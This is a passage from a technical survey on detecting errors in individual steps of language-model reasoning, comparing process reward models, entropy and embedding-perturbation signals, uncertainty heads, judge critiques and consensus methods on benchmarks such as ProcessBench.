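Majority voting works less well on hard proofs, where only a few readings may find the flaw. *AdvancedMathBench* (2026) accepts a proof only if all eight readings accept it. Suppose the readings are independent and each has a 30% chance of finding a real flaw. At least one of the eight finds it 94% of the time, but a majority finds it only 6% of the time. The strict rule also produces more false alarms. If each reading wrongly rejects 5% of sound proofs, the rule rejects 34% of them. The full pipeline,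 which includes a specially trained verifier, scored 82.1 on the paper's own F1 measure and clearly beat GPT-5.5 on held-out proofs.

A researcher who plants an error knows where it is. Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar (2025), in *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, added errors to expert solutions and used them as bad examples, so that their scorer could not tell good from bad by writing style alone. The scorer's best accuracy at locating errors was 86.1%. Zhang, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *GPRM*, began training with planted errors of fixed types, such as arithmetic mistakes, and then moved to hard examples from PRM800K.

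Planted errors can be easier to find than natural ones. Suppose a program changes the discount from 36 to 34 in a correct chain for the pen problem but leaves the next line as 144 − 36 = 108. The two lines now contradict each other, which exposes the error. When a model makes the error itself, it usually carries the wrong number forward, so the following lines are consistent with it.

### Comparing the labels

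Zhang, Zheng and colleagues compared their rollout-trained and human-trained scorers with a third, trained on a model judge's labels. All three are 7-billion-parameter Qwen models tested on ProcessBench. The rollout and judge labels cover the same solutions, and the human labels come from PRM800K. The table gives the F1 scores.

| Training labels | Solutions | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH | Average |
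|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rollouts | 860,000 | 74.0 | 47.3 | 19.4 | 19.8 | 40.1 |
| Model judge | 860,000 | 60.9 | 49.5 | 39.4 | 36.1 | 46.5 |
| Human | 264,000 | 68.2 | 62.6 | 50.7 | 44.3 | 56.5 |

The judge's lead over rollouts is the easiest result to interpret, because only the labels differ. The human advantage is harder to interpret because PRM800K contains different solutions and people also wrote the test labels. Still, the human-trained scorer led by a wide margin on the two olympiad sets despite training only on MATH problems.

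The scorer trained on rollouts was the best on school arithmetic and by far the worst on olympiad problems. On Omni-MATH, it located 12.1% of the first errors and accepted only 54.4% of the error-free chains. This is consistent with a completer that often fails to reach the right answer even after a correct step.

Rollout-trained scorers also do badly on faulty chains that reach the right answer. ProcessBench has 521 such chains across four sets of problems. Averaged over the four sets, a scorer trained on Math-Shepherd, an open set of rollout labels, located the error in 3.8% of these chains, compared with 38.2% for the PRM800K scorer.

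Zhang, Zheng and colleagues had more success when they combined rollouts with a judge. They kept a solution only if both put the error in the same place, which left about 40% of the data. A scorer trained on this smaller set did about as well as one trained on all the judge's labels. Hard labels did much better than soft ones after filtering, although the two had been about equal before. Requiring several successful rollouts for a positive label, instead of one, made the results worse. A scorer would then learn that a correct step on a hard problem is an error, just because the completer usually fails from there.

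Rollout labels can be improved without a judge. Ding and colleagues softened their adjusted labels just before the apparent error and reached 59.1 on ProcessBench, slightly above the PRM800K scorer's 56.5. But automatic labels don't always work. In *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026), a scorer trained on pseudo-labels (automatic stand-ins for human labels) got a very low F1, and the strongest scorer had additional large-scale step supervision.

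### Scores in 2026

In November 2026, Zhang, Jiao and colleagues reported an average score of 75.8 on ProcessBench for their 14-billion-parameter model, the highest of the trained step scorers in their table. The table omits the 72-billion-parameter scorer that Zhang, Zheng and colleagues trained on filtered labels in January 2025, which scored 78.3. In October 2026, *LeanPRM* reported a score of 79.5 for Qwen3 8B, a small model with no extra training as a verifier, and further training barely changed the score.

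The highest score in the November table is 87.9, for OpenAI's o1-mini, and it dates from 2024. None of these comparisons includes a frontier model from 2026. The best current score is therefore probably well above 87.9, and the gap between o1-mini and the newer step scorers mostly reflects which models researchers chose to test.

*Hard2Verify* (2025) is a harder benchmark, with human labels for every step of solutions by frontier models. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) reports that it contains 200 proofs for 80 problems from olympiads and the Putnam, an undergraduate contest. The benchmark tests how well a verifier judges individual steps, judges whole solutions and finds the first error.

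Skill at judging mathematical steps also transfers poorly to other kinds of reasoning. The 72-billion-parameter scorer that got 78.3 on ProcessBench scored 36.7 on deductive problems and 35.8 on inductive ones in *LSR-Ben* (2026), a test of logical and scientific reasoning. When the steps come from agents that use tools, too, finding the first error is harder than judging steps in general. The best model in *AgentProcessBench* (2026) labelled 81.6% of steps correctly but found the first error in only 65.8% of cases.

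### Origin and symptom

An error in one step may become apparent only at a later step. Suppose the pen chain has a fifth line, "Check: 110 is three quarters of 144." A checker that reads forwards and misses the bad discount in step 3 will accept the subtraction in step 4 and then reject step 5, which is wrong only because of the error in step 3.

*The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a medical case about a ten-year-old boy with recent-onset diabetes. Step 2 of the reasoning chain asserts a cause without support. Steps 3 and 4 give a plausible discussion of genes and immune cells, and step 5 refers to "furosemide-producing beta cells", though furosemide is a diuretic and beta cells produce insulin. GoV, a method that checks a chain forwards in blocks, identified step 5 as the error. The paper's own method, PRO, correctly identified step 2.

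PRO needs no training and works by prompting a language model in three stages:

1. **Check both sides of each step.** The model judges whether the step follows from the question and the accepted steps before it, and whether it is a sound basis for the next step. If it fails the first test, PRO rejects it. If it passes the first but fails the second, PRO treats it as a mismatch.
2. **Look closer at mismatches.** PRO splits the step and its successor into smaller pieces and checks them again. The first rejection or surviving mismatch marks where the trouble shows.
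3. **Look for the source.** The model proposes up to five suspects from the whole chain, and PRO makes sure that the marked step is among them. It rewrites each suspect, repeats the checks on the rewritten version, and has the model choose the most likely origin.

In the five-line pen chain, step 4 follows from step 3 but can't support the claim in step 5, so PRO would mark step 4 even if the model had missed the incorrect discount. The third stage could then trace the error back to step 3. The rewriting test is imperfect evidence because a correct repair may seem to conflict with the steps after it. If PRO corrects the discount to 36, for example, the next line still subtracts 34.

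Wang and colleagues prove that adding the second check can never delay the first alarm. This follows from the definition, since the program takes the earliest alarm from a larger set. An earlier alarm is not necessarily correct, so the experiments matter more than the proof. The table shows F1 for locating the first error, calculated from the paper's accuracies on faulty and sound chains. The arithmetic set is the GSM8K part of ProcessBench. The medical set has 225 sound chains and 225 copies with planted errors.

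| Model doing the checking | Arithmetic: GoV | Arithmetic: PRO | Medical: GoV | Medical: PRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 79.3 | 79.1 | 41.2 | 51.2 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 82.1 | 83.2 | 42.5 | 50.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 86.8 | 87.4 | 43.0 | 45.3 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 79.1 | 80.1 | 21.8 | 41.3 |

PRO and GoV perform almost equally on arithmetic. With DeepSeek-V3.2, PRO located the error in two more of the 207 faulty chains than GoV did. Its medical gains are much larger, about ten points on average, but it also raises more false alarms. With DeepSeek-V3.2, it passed 48.9% of the sound medical chains, against 59.1% for GoV. PRO located at most 42.2% of the planted errors with any of the four models, and natural medical errors might behave differently.

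A controlled arithmetic task better supports the explanation. Wang and colleagues varied the problem size and used Llama-3.3-70B as the checker. GoV scored slightly higher than PRO on the smallest problems (99.4% to 98.4%), but PRO scored higher on the largest (56.5% to 46.6%). In a longer chain, the symptom of an error can appear further from the error itself, which should make the error harder to catch with a forward check.

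The parts of PRO seem to work only in combination. With Qwen2.5-32B on the arithmetic set, the full method scored 79.1. Without the final choice among suspected steps, it scored 57.8, below the 68.6 of a version with none of the three additions. Rechecking that changes the error signal without tracing it to its source can evidently lower the score.

Reading ahead also helps a trained scorer. Zhang, Jiao and colleagues give their scorer the question, the earlier steps with its own verdicts on them, the current step and all the later steps. In their analysis, access to the later steps cut the share of cases with a misplaced first error from 37.6% to 15.7%. Much of the gain came from correcting the reverse of the symptom problem, in which a scorer marks an odd-looking detour as wrong even though later steps justify it. A score that uses later steps is not strictly step-level. Reading ahead requires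 no extra generation when the chain is complete, but a system that scores a step during a search must first generate the rest of the solution.

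## How the uncertainty of a single step is measured

Once researchers have chains with the wrong steps labelled, they can test which signals find those steps. A signal can come from the model's own predictions, from a second model that reads the text, or from a comparison with other solutions to the same problem. These signals differ a lot in what they require. The last column of the table shows whether researchers have tested each signal against trained process reward models at finding wrong steps.

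| Signal | What the scorer needs | Extra work for one chain | Compared with trained PRMs? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability or entropy | Token probabilities | Almost none | Yes |
| Sensitivity to altered embeddings | An open model | 20 forward passes, or one forward and one backward | No |
| Small network reading internal states | An open model and labelled steps for training | One pass through the small network | Yes |
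| Confidence that the model reports | A prompt, or fine-tuning | One short query per step | Prompted version only |
| Repeated verdicts from a judge | The text and a strong judge | Ten critiques per step | No |
| Agreement with other solutions | The text and known answers | About 20 solutions, or one pass through a trained network | No |

### Token probability and entropy

The cheapest signals use numbers that the model computes anyway. For a step $s$ with tokens $x_1,\dots,x_n$, the average log-probability and the average entropy are

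$$L(s)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\ln p(x_j\mid \text{earlier text}),\qquad \bar H(s)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}H_j$$

where $H_j$ is the entropy of the model's prediction at token $j$. The log-probability depends only on the tokens the model wrote, while the entropy covers everything it might have written.

Most tokens add almost nothing to the average entropy. *Beyond the 80/20 Rule* (2025) found that about half of the tokens in its chains had an entropy below 0.01, and only 20% were above 0.672. The uncertain tokens tend to be forks, where the text could take different directions. According to *Mitigating Overthinking in Large Reasoning Language Models via Reasoning Path Deviation Monitoring* (2026), a few transition words contribute most of the total, so average entropy roughly measures how often such words occur.

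This can make a correct step look more uncertain than a wrong one. Suppose steps 2 and 3 of the pen chain have 15 tokens each, and all but one of the tokens in each step have an entropy of 0.02. In step 3, the model gives 34 and 36 equal probability, so that token has an entropy of 0.69 and the step averages 0.065. In step 2, the arithmetic is certain, but four opening words are equally likely, so the first token has an entropy of 1.39 and the step averages 0.111.

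*GUT* (2026) averages over short windows inside the step so that easy tokens elsewhere in the step don't dilute local uncertainty. With windows of three tokens, the highest average rises to 0.24 in step 3, but to 0.48 in step 2. Windows therefore reduce the dilution but don't distinguish uncertainty about wording from uncertainty about a number. *ARES* (2025) found that short windows identified the tokens that matter for reasoning better than single tokens did, but that windows of 16 to 32 tokens diluted the signal again.

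Entropy rises wherever the model has several plausible ways to continue, even if all of them are acceptable. *Reasoning Pattern Matters* (2025) gives the example of "company" and "company's", which can split the probability without changing the argument. A choice of method also raises entropy. The pen problem can be solved by subtracting a quarter of 144 from 144 or by taking three quarters of 144, so high entropy between these two methods does not indicate an error.

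A model can make an arithmetic error with almost no uncertainty. If it is 95% sure of 34, the entropy at that point is 0.20, compared with 1.39 for the harmless choice of an opening word. Parts of formulas usually have low entropy because the model is carrying out a plan it has already chosen. *Where Hindsight Credit Can Reside* (2026) compared a correct and an incorrect response and found this pattern in both.

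The test results are correspondingly weak. In their paper on Stepwise Confidence Attribution, Liu and colleagues tested three models on school arithmetic (GSM8K), competition mathematics (MATH) and MoreHopQA, whose questions require several linked facts. Across the nine combinations of model and dataset, average entropy separated right steps from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.41 to 0.61, and five of the nine values were within 0.04 of chance (0.5). The AUROC for average log-probability ranged from 0.25 to 0.51. A value below 0.5 means wrong steps tended to have higher probability than right ones.

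Inherited errors probably explain part of this, since a model can write the steps after a mistake with full confidence. When Liu and colleagues kept only the first error in each MoreHopQA chain, the AUROC of log-probability rose for all three models, for example from 0.32 to 0.47 for Phi-4-reasoning. It still didn't reach 0.5. The AUROC of average entropy rose from 0.60 to 0.68 for Phi-4-reasoning but hardly changed for the other two models.

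Confidence based on token probabilities can also become less reliable later in a chain. *Entropy trajectory shape predicts LLM reasoning reliability* (2026) reports that the calibration error of this confidence rose from 0.186 at the first step to 0.312 at the eighth. The study had no step labels, so it compared the confidence at each step with the correctness of the final answer.

### Sensitivity to small changes in the embeddings

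A language model turns each token into a list of numbers, called an embedding, before processing it. In *Embedding Perturbation may Better Reflect Intermediate-Step Uncertainty in LLM Reasoning*, Wen, He and colleagues (2026) alter these numbers slightly but keep the text the same, then measure how the probability of each written token changes. If a tiny change to the embeddings of earlier tokens makes a written token such as "34" much less likely, the model was close to writing something else.

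The random version adds noise $\Delta$ to all the embeddings, repeats this 20 times, and takes the variance of the log-probability:

$$U_{\text{rand}}(x_t)=\operatorname{Var}_{\Delta}\big[\ln p(x_t\mid H_{<t}+\Delta_{<t})\big]$$

Here $H_{<t}$ stands for the embeddings of all tokens before $x_t$. The adversarial version makes one deliberate change instead. It computes the direction that lowers the probability of the whole response, moves the embeddings a small distance $\alpha$ that way, and records how far each token's log-probability drops:

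$$\hat H = H-\alpha\,\operatorname{sgn}\nabla_H\sum_i \ln p(x_i\mid H_{<i}),\qquad U_{\text{adv}}(x_t)=\ln p(x_t\mid H_{<t})-\ln p(x_t\mid \hat H_{<t})$$

A single pass gives the new probabilities for every token in the response, so the method takes little compute. With Llama-3.1-8B, the random version added about 0.90 seconds per response, while the adversarial version added 0.28 seconds but needed 3 GB of extra memory. Both require an open model, because the user has to feed in altered embeddings.

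The theory behind the method concerns rival tokens. When a change makes the written token less likely, at least one other token must become more likely. Let $\gamma$ be the distance the embeddings would have to move before the two were equally probable, and $\delta$ the gradient of the written token's log-probability. If the gap between the two log-probabilities is at most $C$ and changes roughly in a straight line, Wen and colleagues show that approximately

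$$\gamma \le \frac{C}{\lVert\delta\rVert_2}$$

High sensitivity means that the gradient is large, so the point where the model switches to the rival token is nearby. Low sensitivity does not guarantee that this point is far away, because sensitivity gives only an upper limit on the distance. A nearby switching point also does not show which of the two tokens is right.

The strongest rival isn't always the second most probable token. In one logic puzzle, the model wrote that a person was "telling" the truth, although its earlier steps implied she was lying. The words "lying" and "actually" were tied for second, so an ordinary comparison of probabilities couldn't distinguish them, but only "lying" became much more probable after the change.

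To test the method, Wen and colleagues took chains with wrong answers and asked GPT-5.2 to find the first wrong step in each. Its choices agreed with human judgement in about 91% of the cases they checked. They counted a hit when at least one of a method's three highest-scoring tokens fell inside that step. The table shows the hit rates on MATH and on logic problems from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks.

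| Model | MATH: entropy | MATH: adversarial | Logic: entropy | Logic: adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 38% | 54% | 28% | 38% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 30% | 40% | 22% | 37% |
| Mistral-7B | 32% | 46% | 21% | 43% |

The improvement over entropy is consistent, but the absolute rates are hard to interpret without a random baseline, because a long wrong step contains more tokens and is easier to hit by chance. In a stricter test, each method had to pick the single most suspicious sentence. On MATH with Llama, the adversarial version picked the first wrong sentence 35% of the time, against 26% for the best older method.

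Free choices of wording still cause false alarms. In one Qwen chain, the word "what" after "let's summarize" scored higher than the actual error. The method also does badly on knowledge errors. One model wrongly wrote that the Australian politician Billy Snedden was born in Melbourne, probably because it associates Australian politicians with that city. Small changes to the embeddings don't disturb such an association. In a test on factual statements in biographies written by Qwen, the adversarial score had an AUROC of 0.55, while a method that compares several sampled biographies reached 0.88.

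### Small networks that read internal states

Researchers can train a network to recognise errors from a language model's internal signals instead of choosing a formula. In *Reasoning with Confidence*, Ni, Fadeeva and colleagues (2025) attach a small network, called an uncertainty head (UHead), to a language model without changing the model itself. For each token, the UHead receives the model's raw scores for the leading candidates and its attention weights on the previous one to three tokens, which indicate how strongly the model draws on them. The UHead processes these features, averages the results over the step, and outputs a probability that the step is wrong. It has 9.8 million parameters, less than a seven-hundredth of the size of a 7-billion-parameter process reward model.

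The training labels come from a judge model. Qwen3-8B wrote three solutions to each of 10,800 problems from PRM800K, and a judge with access to the correct answers labelled every step. Ni and colleagues tried DeepSeek-R1 as the judge and also had Qwen3-8B label its own solutions.

Performance was measured by the area under the precision-recall curve (PR-AUC), where precision is the share of flagged steps that are wrong. The chance level of PR-AUC, unlike that of AUROC, depends on how common errors are. If 13% of steps are wrong, random scoring gives a PR-AUC of about 0.13. The table gives averages over three mathematics sets and five sets of planning problems and general questions. All steps come from Qwen3-8B.

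| Scorer | Mathematics | Planning and questions | All eight sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.129 | 0.368 | 0.278 |
| Token entropy | 0.173 | 0.390 | 0.309 |
| Semantic entropy (ten resampled steps) | 0.182 | 0.409 | 0.324 |
| UHead, DeepSeek-R1 labels | 0.441 | 0.617 | 0.551 |
| UHead, Qwen3-8B labels | 0.461 | 0.618 | 0.559 |
| 7B process reward model, human labels | 0.500 | 0.594 | 0.559 |
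| 7B process reward model, filtered labels | 0.514 | 0.595 | 0.565 |

Token entropy and semantic entropy barely improve on chance, while the UHeads come close to the best process reward models. Both kinds of scorer were trained on mathematics, where the reward models do better. The UHeads do better elsewhere, mainly because of their results on planning problems. On science questions, however, an 8-billion-parameter reward model that is weaker overall scored 0.518, well above either UHead.

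DeepSeek-R1 also labelled the test steps, so a UHead trained on its labels might simply have learned how DeepSeek-R1 tends to label steps. The UHead trained on Qwen's labels did just as well, so this probably explains little of the result. The test labels are also reasonably accurate, matching human labels on 95% of a PRM800K sample and on 87% to 99% of the steps in six other sets.

Internal states seem to contain information that the text lacks. Ni and colleagues trained a simple formula to combine a UHead's score with the score of the reward model trained on human labels. On MATH, the combination reached 0.613 and the reward model alone reached 0.586. On GSM8K, they reached 0.674 and 0.613.

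The evidence from long reasoning traces is less encouraging. In *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026) trained probes, small networks that read a model's internal vectors, on traces from Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters. The probes had to find the step at which a trace becomes unrecoverable, meaning that from then on, no more than 10% of rollouts from any step the researchers checked reach the right answer.

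This point tends to come late, at a median of 70% of the way through for the smaller model and 75% for the larger, so a rule that always predicts the same relative position does fairly well without using the trace's content. On 2,289 traces from the smaller model, Subhnil and colleagues counted a prediction as correct if it was within two steps of the target. A probe trained for this task did not beat the position rule in any of ten runs. Averaging five probes beat it under one of two training settings. With the larger model, the one type of probe they tested did worse than the rule every time.

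Subhnil and colleagues suspect that noisy labels hide a real signal, since the labels come from only 4 to 16 rollouts at each point. Some of the vectors also came from the wrong place in the trace. The two studies don't contradict each other, because they use different features and targets. The chains in the UHead study were also limited to 256 tokens, while every step in the Qwen3 study had at least 400. The position rule still gives a reason for caution about UHead, whose main comparison includes a random score but no rule based on position. Some of UHead's advantage over chance could therefore come from learning where errors usually occur.

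### Confidence that the model reports

A user without access to a model's internals can ask it how confident it is, but the answers are not very informative. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that stated scores cluster near the top of the scale regardless of how well the model performs. The paper also found a well-calibrated estimate of accuracy inside the models, but it lies in a direction almost perpendicular to the one that governs stated confidence (cosine similarity below 0.04). The stated number therefore changes almost independently of the internal estimate.

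A related method, P(True), asks the model whether a step is correct and uses the probability of the answer "true" as the score. In tests by Liu and colleagues, its AUROC for individual steps was between 0.40 and 0.53. Ni and colleagues found that its average PR-AUC was 0.302, compared with 0.278 for a random score and 0.565 for the best process reward model.

The wording of a step also conveys confidence, whether or not anyone asks for it. *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* compares the confidence expressed in a step, $D(s_i)$, with an estimate of the model's internal confidence, $C(s_i)$:

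$$F(s_i)=1-\lvert D(s_i)-C(s_i)\rvert$$

Step 3 of the pen chain states the discount without hedging, so $D$ is close to 1. If the model's internal confidence is 0.55, $F$ is also 0.55, and the wording overstates this confidence. A high $F$ means only that the wording matches the internal confidence, so a false step also scores close to 1 if it is stated firmly and the internal confidence is high.

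Training can make reported confidence more useful. *Mind the Generation Process* (Han, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes FineCE, a method that teaches a model to output a confidence score for an unfinished solution. To create the training targets, FineCE cuts each solution at several points and computes a soft rollout label from $k$ continuations at each point.

Branching into $k$ continuations at every cut would soon require too many continuations. FineCE therefore groups the first set of unfinished solutions by meaning into $m$ clusters and continues from one representative of each. With $T$ cuts, this reduces the number of generated continuations from $k+k^2+\dots+k^{T+1}$ to $k(1+mT)$, or from 4,680 to 56 when $k=8$, $m=2$ and $T=3$. Once the model is trained, a program can get a score with one short query at the end of each paragraph.

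Han and colleagues tested FineCE with three models on six datasets. After the first paragraph of a solution, FineCE predicted whether the final answer would be right with an AUROC of 0.66 to 0.74, compared with 0.53 to 0.64 for LeCo, a method based on token probabilities. On GSM8K with Llama2-13B, it also cut the calibration error from 0.192 to 0.093. With Qwen2.5-7B on GSM8K, however, the two methods tied at an AUROC of 0.65 near the end of the solution.

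An optional refinement uses text that comes later. It samples $w$ continuations, scores each at the next checkpoint, and blends the average with the original score $C_j$:

$$C'_j=\alpha C_j+(1-\alpha)\frac{1}{w}\sum_{b=1}^{w}C'^{(b)}_{j+1}$$

For example, if the first paragraph scores 0.8, the continuations average 0.4 and $\alpha$ is 0.5, the revised score is 0.6. On one set of common-sense questions, looking further ahead this way reduced the calibration error of Llama2-7B from 0.153 to 0.126, but generating the extra continuations takes up much of the time that a quick query saves.

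FineCE's scores, like the rollout labels they are based on, predict whether the final answer will be correct, not whether a step is valid. A sharp drop between two scores may point to an error, but Han and colleagues did not test the scores against step labels.

### Several verdicts from a judge

A judge model can look for errors that the original model was confident about. It can also be unsure of its own verdict. Ye, Melo and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Step-wise Verification with Generative Reward Models*, measure that doubt with a method called CoT Entropy. For each step, the judge writes a short critique and then answers whether the step contains an error. The program repeats this ten times with enough randomness to produce different critiques. If $p_j$ is the probability of "error" after critique $j$, the calculation is essentially

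$$\bar p=\frac{1}{10}\sum_{j=1}^{10}p_j,\qquad H=-\bar p\ln\bar p-(1-\bar p)\ln(1-\bar p)$$

Suppose seven critiques of step 3 firmly conclude that the discount is wrong and three firmly accept it. Then $\bar p$ is 0.7 and the entropy is 0.61 nats. The entropy would be the same if only three had found the error, so it indicates how far to trust the verdict, but $\bar p$ is needed to tell which verdict the critiques favor.

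Ye and colleagues used Qwen2-Math-72B to judge 1,152 steps from PRM800K, 129 of which contained errors. CoT Entropy predicted whether the judge's verdict was right with an AUROC of 0.680. A method that compared the wording of the ten outputs did almost as well, at 0.661. These figures are not comparable with AUROCs for predicting whether the step itself was right.

The judge performed poorly, with 77.4% of its verdicts correct, compared with the 88.9% it would have scored by accepting every step. Accepting every step would find no errors, though, while the judge had an F1 score of 0.400 for finding them. The F1 score rose when Ye and colleagues discarded the most uncertain verdicts, so the entropy was useful for deciding which verdicts to keep.

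The paper also separates two sources of uncertainty. A $\bar p$ of 0.5 can mean that half of the critiques firmly find an error and half firmly find none, or that every critique is undecided. Subtracting the average entropy of the individual verdicts from $H$ leaves only the disagreement between critiques. This disagreement was almost as good as the full entropy at detecting wrong verdicts, which suggests that most of the detectable mistakes come from gaps in the judge's knowledge. If the judge misses an error in all ten critiques, the measured uncertainty is still low.

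The method works on text from any model, open or closed, but it takes a lot of computation. The solutions averaged 7.7 steps, so scoring one solution takes about 77 critiques from a 72-billion-parameter model. A version that only counts verdicts doesn't need the judge's token probabilities, but it performed worse. Ye and colleagues did not compare the method with a separately trained process reward model.

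### Agreement with other solutions

The remaining approach compares a step with other attempts at the same problem. Correct solutions to the pen problem can differ in order and wording, but many will contain the 144-dollar total or the 36-dollar discount. A 34-dollar discount should be rare among them. Liu and colleagues use this idea in Stepwise Confidence Attribution. They sample 20 chains for each problem, keep those with the right answer, and give a step high confidence if it matches what those chains have in common.

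The simpler version measures similarity of meaning. If $\mathcal C$ is the set of correct chains, the confidence of step $s_i$ is

$$c_i=\frac{1}{|\mathcal C|}\sum_{S\in\mathcal C}\max_{t\in S}\operatorname{sim}(s_i,t)$$

The program finds the step $t$ in each correct chain that is most similar to $s_i$, then averages these maximum similarities across the chains. A variant uses the average similarity within each chain instead of the maximum. The similarity can be the cosine between sentence embeddings or the output of an entailment model, which predicts whether one sentence follows from another.

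The choice between cosine similarity and an entailment model matters for arithmetic. "The discount is 34 dollars" and "The discount is 36 dollars" have nearly identical embeddings, though they contradict each other. This may be why the maximum cosine had AUROCs of only 0.35 to 0.53 on GSM8K, while the maximum from the entailment model reached 0.66 to 0.75.

The graph version also considers how the steps depend on one another:

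1. **Build graphs.** The model writes its solution in a structured format. A program turns it into a graph whose nodes are intermediate results and whose links are the operations that produce them.
2. **Find the common parts.** The program compares the graph with that of each correct solution and looks for the largest part they share, allowing for differences in wording. Each step gets a target $m_i$, the share of correct graphs that contain it in the common part.
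3. **Train a scorer.** A small network learns to predict these targets from 2,000 graphs. Its output $p_i$ for each step is the confidence score.

The training loss is $H(p)+\lambda\,\mathrm{CE}(p,m)$. The cross-entropy term $\mathrm{CE}(p,m)$ penalises scores that differ from the consensus, and the entropy term $H(p)$ pushes scores toward a clear yes or no. Both versions follow from the information bottleneck, the principle of keeping as little of an input as possible while preserving what predicts the outcome, here a correct solution.

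The trained network doesn't need the right answer or any other solutions when it scores a new chain. It scored the GSM8K chains in 0.05 hours, compared with 19 hours for comparing graphs directly, and had a slightly higher AUROC.

The table gives the AUROC for separating right steps from wrong ones. The similarity column uses the entailment model with the maximum rule.

| Dataset | Model | Average entropy | Similarity version | Graph version |
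|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.41 | 0.71 | 0.69 |
| GSM8K | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 0.52 | 0.75 | 0.73 |
| GSM8K | Phi-4-reasoning | 0.46 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| MoreHopQA | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.55 | 0.49 | 0.65 |
| MoreHopQA | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 0.61 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| MoreHopQA | Phi-4-reasoning | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.66 |
| MATH | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.59 |
| MATH | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.58 |
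| MATH | Phi-4-reasoning | 0.52 | 0.60 | 0.69 |

The graph version had the best AUROC of the methods tested in seven of the nine settings, with values from 0.58 to 0.81. The exceptions were two models on GSM8K. The graph version clearly outperformed entropy, but two of its three results on competition mathematics were below 0.6, which is too low to locate errors reliably.

The method needs known answers, which limits its use. Someone who knows the answer can already tell that the pen chain is wrong, and the step scores show where it went wrong. That helps with diagnosing a model or cleaning training data, but a deployed system usually has no answer key. Liu and colleagues therefore tried treating the majority answer among the 20 chains as correct. On MoreHopQA, the graph version's AUROC fell from 0.65 to 0.57 for Llama, from 0.81 to 0.78 for DeepSeek, and hardly at all for Phi-4.

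The size of the drop depends on how often the majority is right. The chains chosen by majority vote overlapped with the correct ones by about 80% for Phi-4 but only about 28% for Llama. If most chains make the same mistake, the consensus contains it, and a correct step looks like an outlier. Using all 20 chains without selection was even worse, with AUROCs of 0.52 to 0.65.

The step labels also depend on known answers, since GPT-4o made them after seeing the question, the correct answer and the steps. *ScalePRM* found that a judge that knows the answer tends to be too harsh on sound steps in chains that reach a wrong answer. Stepwise Confidence Attribution takes its consensus only from chains that reach the correct answer, so it might share this bias, which would inflate its scores.

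The step scores partly agree with human labels. For 50 wrong chains from each of two models, Liu and colleagues checked whether the lowest-scoring step was the one that a person had identified as wrong. It was in 30 of the chains from Phi-4 and 40 of those from DeepSeek. On PRM800K, the best similarity version reached an AUROC of 0.82 against the human labels. The graph version reached only 0.66, probably because the free-form solutions had no structure for it to use beyond the order of the sentences.

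Detecting only the first error in a chain is a harder test, because it excludes the later steps that follow from that error. On MoreHopQA, the graph version detected first errors with AUROCs of 0.62 to 0.79. For Phi-4, however, plain entropy matched it at 0.68, so much of the graph version's usual advantage for that model may come from detecting later steps affected by an earlier error.

Like any method based on agreement, this one can penalise a correct step that few other solutions contain. For instance, a chain may correctly begin by working out the price of one box of pens when few other solutions do. Of the fifth of steps with the lowest graph scores, 15% to 22% were correct, depending on the model and dataset.

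## Combining step scores into a verdict on the chain

A system that scores every step still has to decide whether to trust the chain as a whole. The chain rule of probability gives a starting point. If $R_i$ is the event that step $i$ is right, then

$$P(R_1,\dots,R_T)=\prod_{i=1}^{T}P(R_i\mid R_1,\dots,R_{i-1})$$

Each factor is conditional on the earlier steps, so the formula holds whether or not errors are independent. Multiplying the pen chain's scores of 0.98, 0.97, 0.55 and 0.95 gives a probability of about 0.50 that every step is right.

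Scoring a chain step by step loses nothing in principle, because a perfect scorer would give 1 to every right step and 0 to every wrong one, and the product of the scores would be 1 only for a chain without errors. Any loss comes from errors in the scores, which can compound. If twenty steps should each score 0.99 but get 0.97, the product is 0.54 instead of 0.82.

### The usual rules

The table applies five aggregation rules to the pen chain and to a twenty-step chain in which one step in the middle scores 0.2 and the other nineteen score 0.95.

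| Rule | Formula | Pen chain | Twenty steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum | $\min_i S_i$ | 0.55 | 0.20 |
| Product | $\prod_i S_i$ | 0.50 | 0.08 |
| Mean | $\frac{1}{T}\sum_i S_i$ | 0.86 | 0.91 |
| Geometric mean | $\left(\prod_i S_i\right)^{1/T}$ | 0.84 | 0.88 |
| Last step | $S_T$ | 0.95 | 0.95 |

The mean almost hides the bad step in the longer chain, since a chain with no weak step would score 0.95. Averaging makes more sense when every step score is a noisy measure of the same thing, such as how hard the problem is for the model, because it cancels some of the noise. *TrajSelector* (2025), a method for choosing among solutions, uses the mean.

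The product lowers the score of long chains even when no step looks weak. Twenty steps at 0.95 give 0.36, while a chain with four steps at 0.95 and one at 0.5 gives 0.41. That ranking is correct if the scores are true probabilities, but if 0.95 is just the highest score the scorer ever gives, the penalty for length is unjustified. The geometric mean removes this penalty, but a single bad step then lowers the score less as the chain gets longer. *Grounding the Score* (2026), which scores reasoning about images, compared five rules in best-of-8 selection and found the geometric mean best or nearly best.

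Multiplying token probabilities makes the length problem much worse. A chain of 200 tokens at 0.99 each has a probability of 0.13, which is the chance of that exact wording, not of the reasoning being right. Ideally, the confidence in an answer would be the sum of the probabilities of all the chains that lead to it, but there are far too many. Li, Qiang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Language Model Uncertainty Quantification with Attention Chain* that most tokens in a chain serve grammar or flow. Their method traces the model's attention weights back from the answer and keeps at most ten influential tokens.

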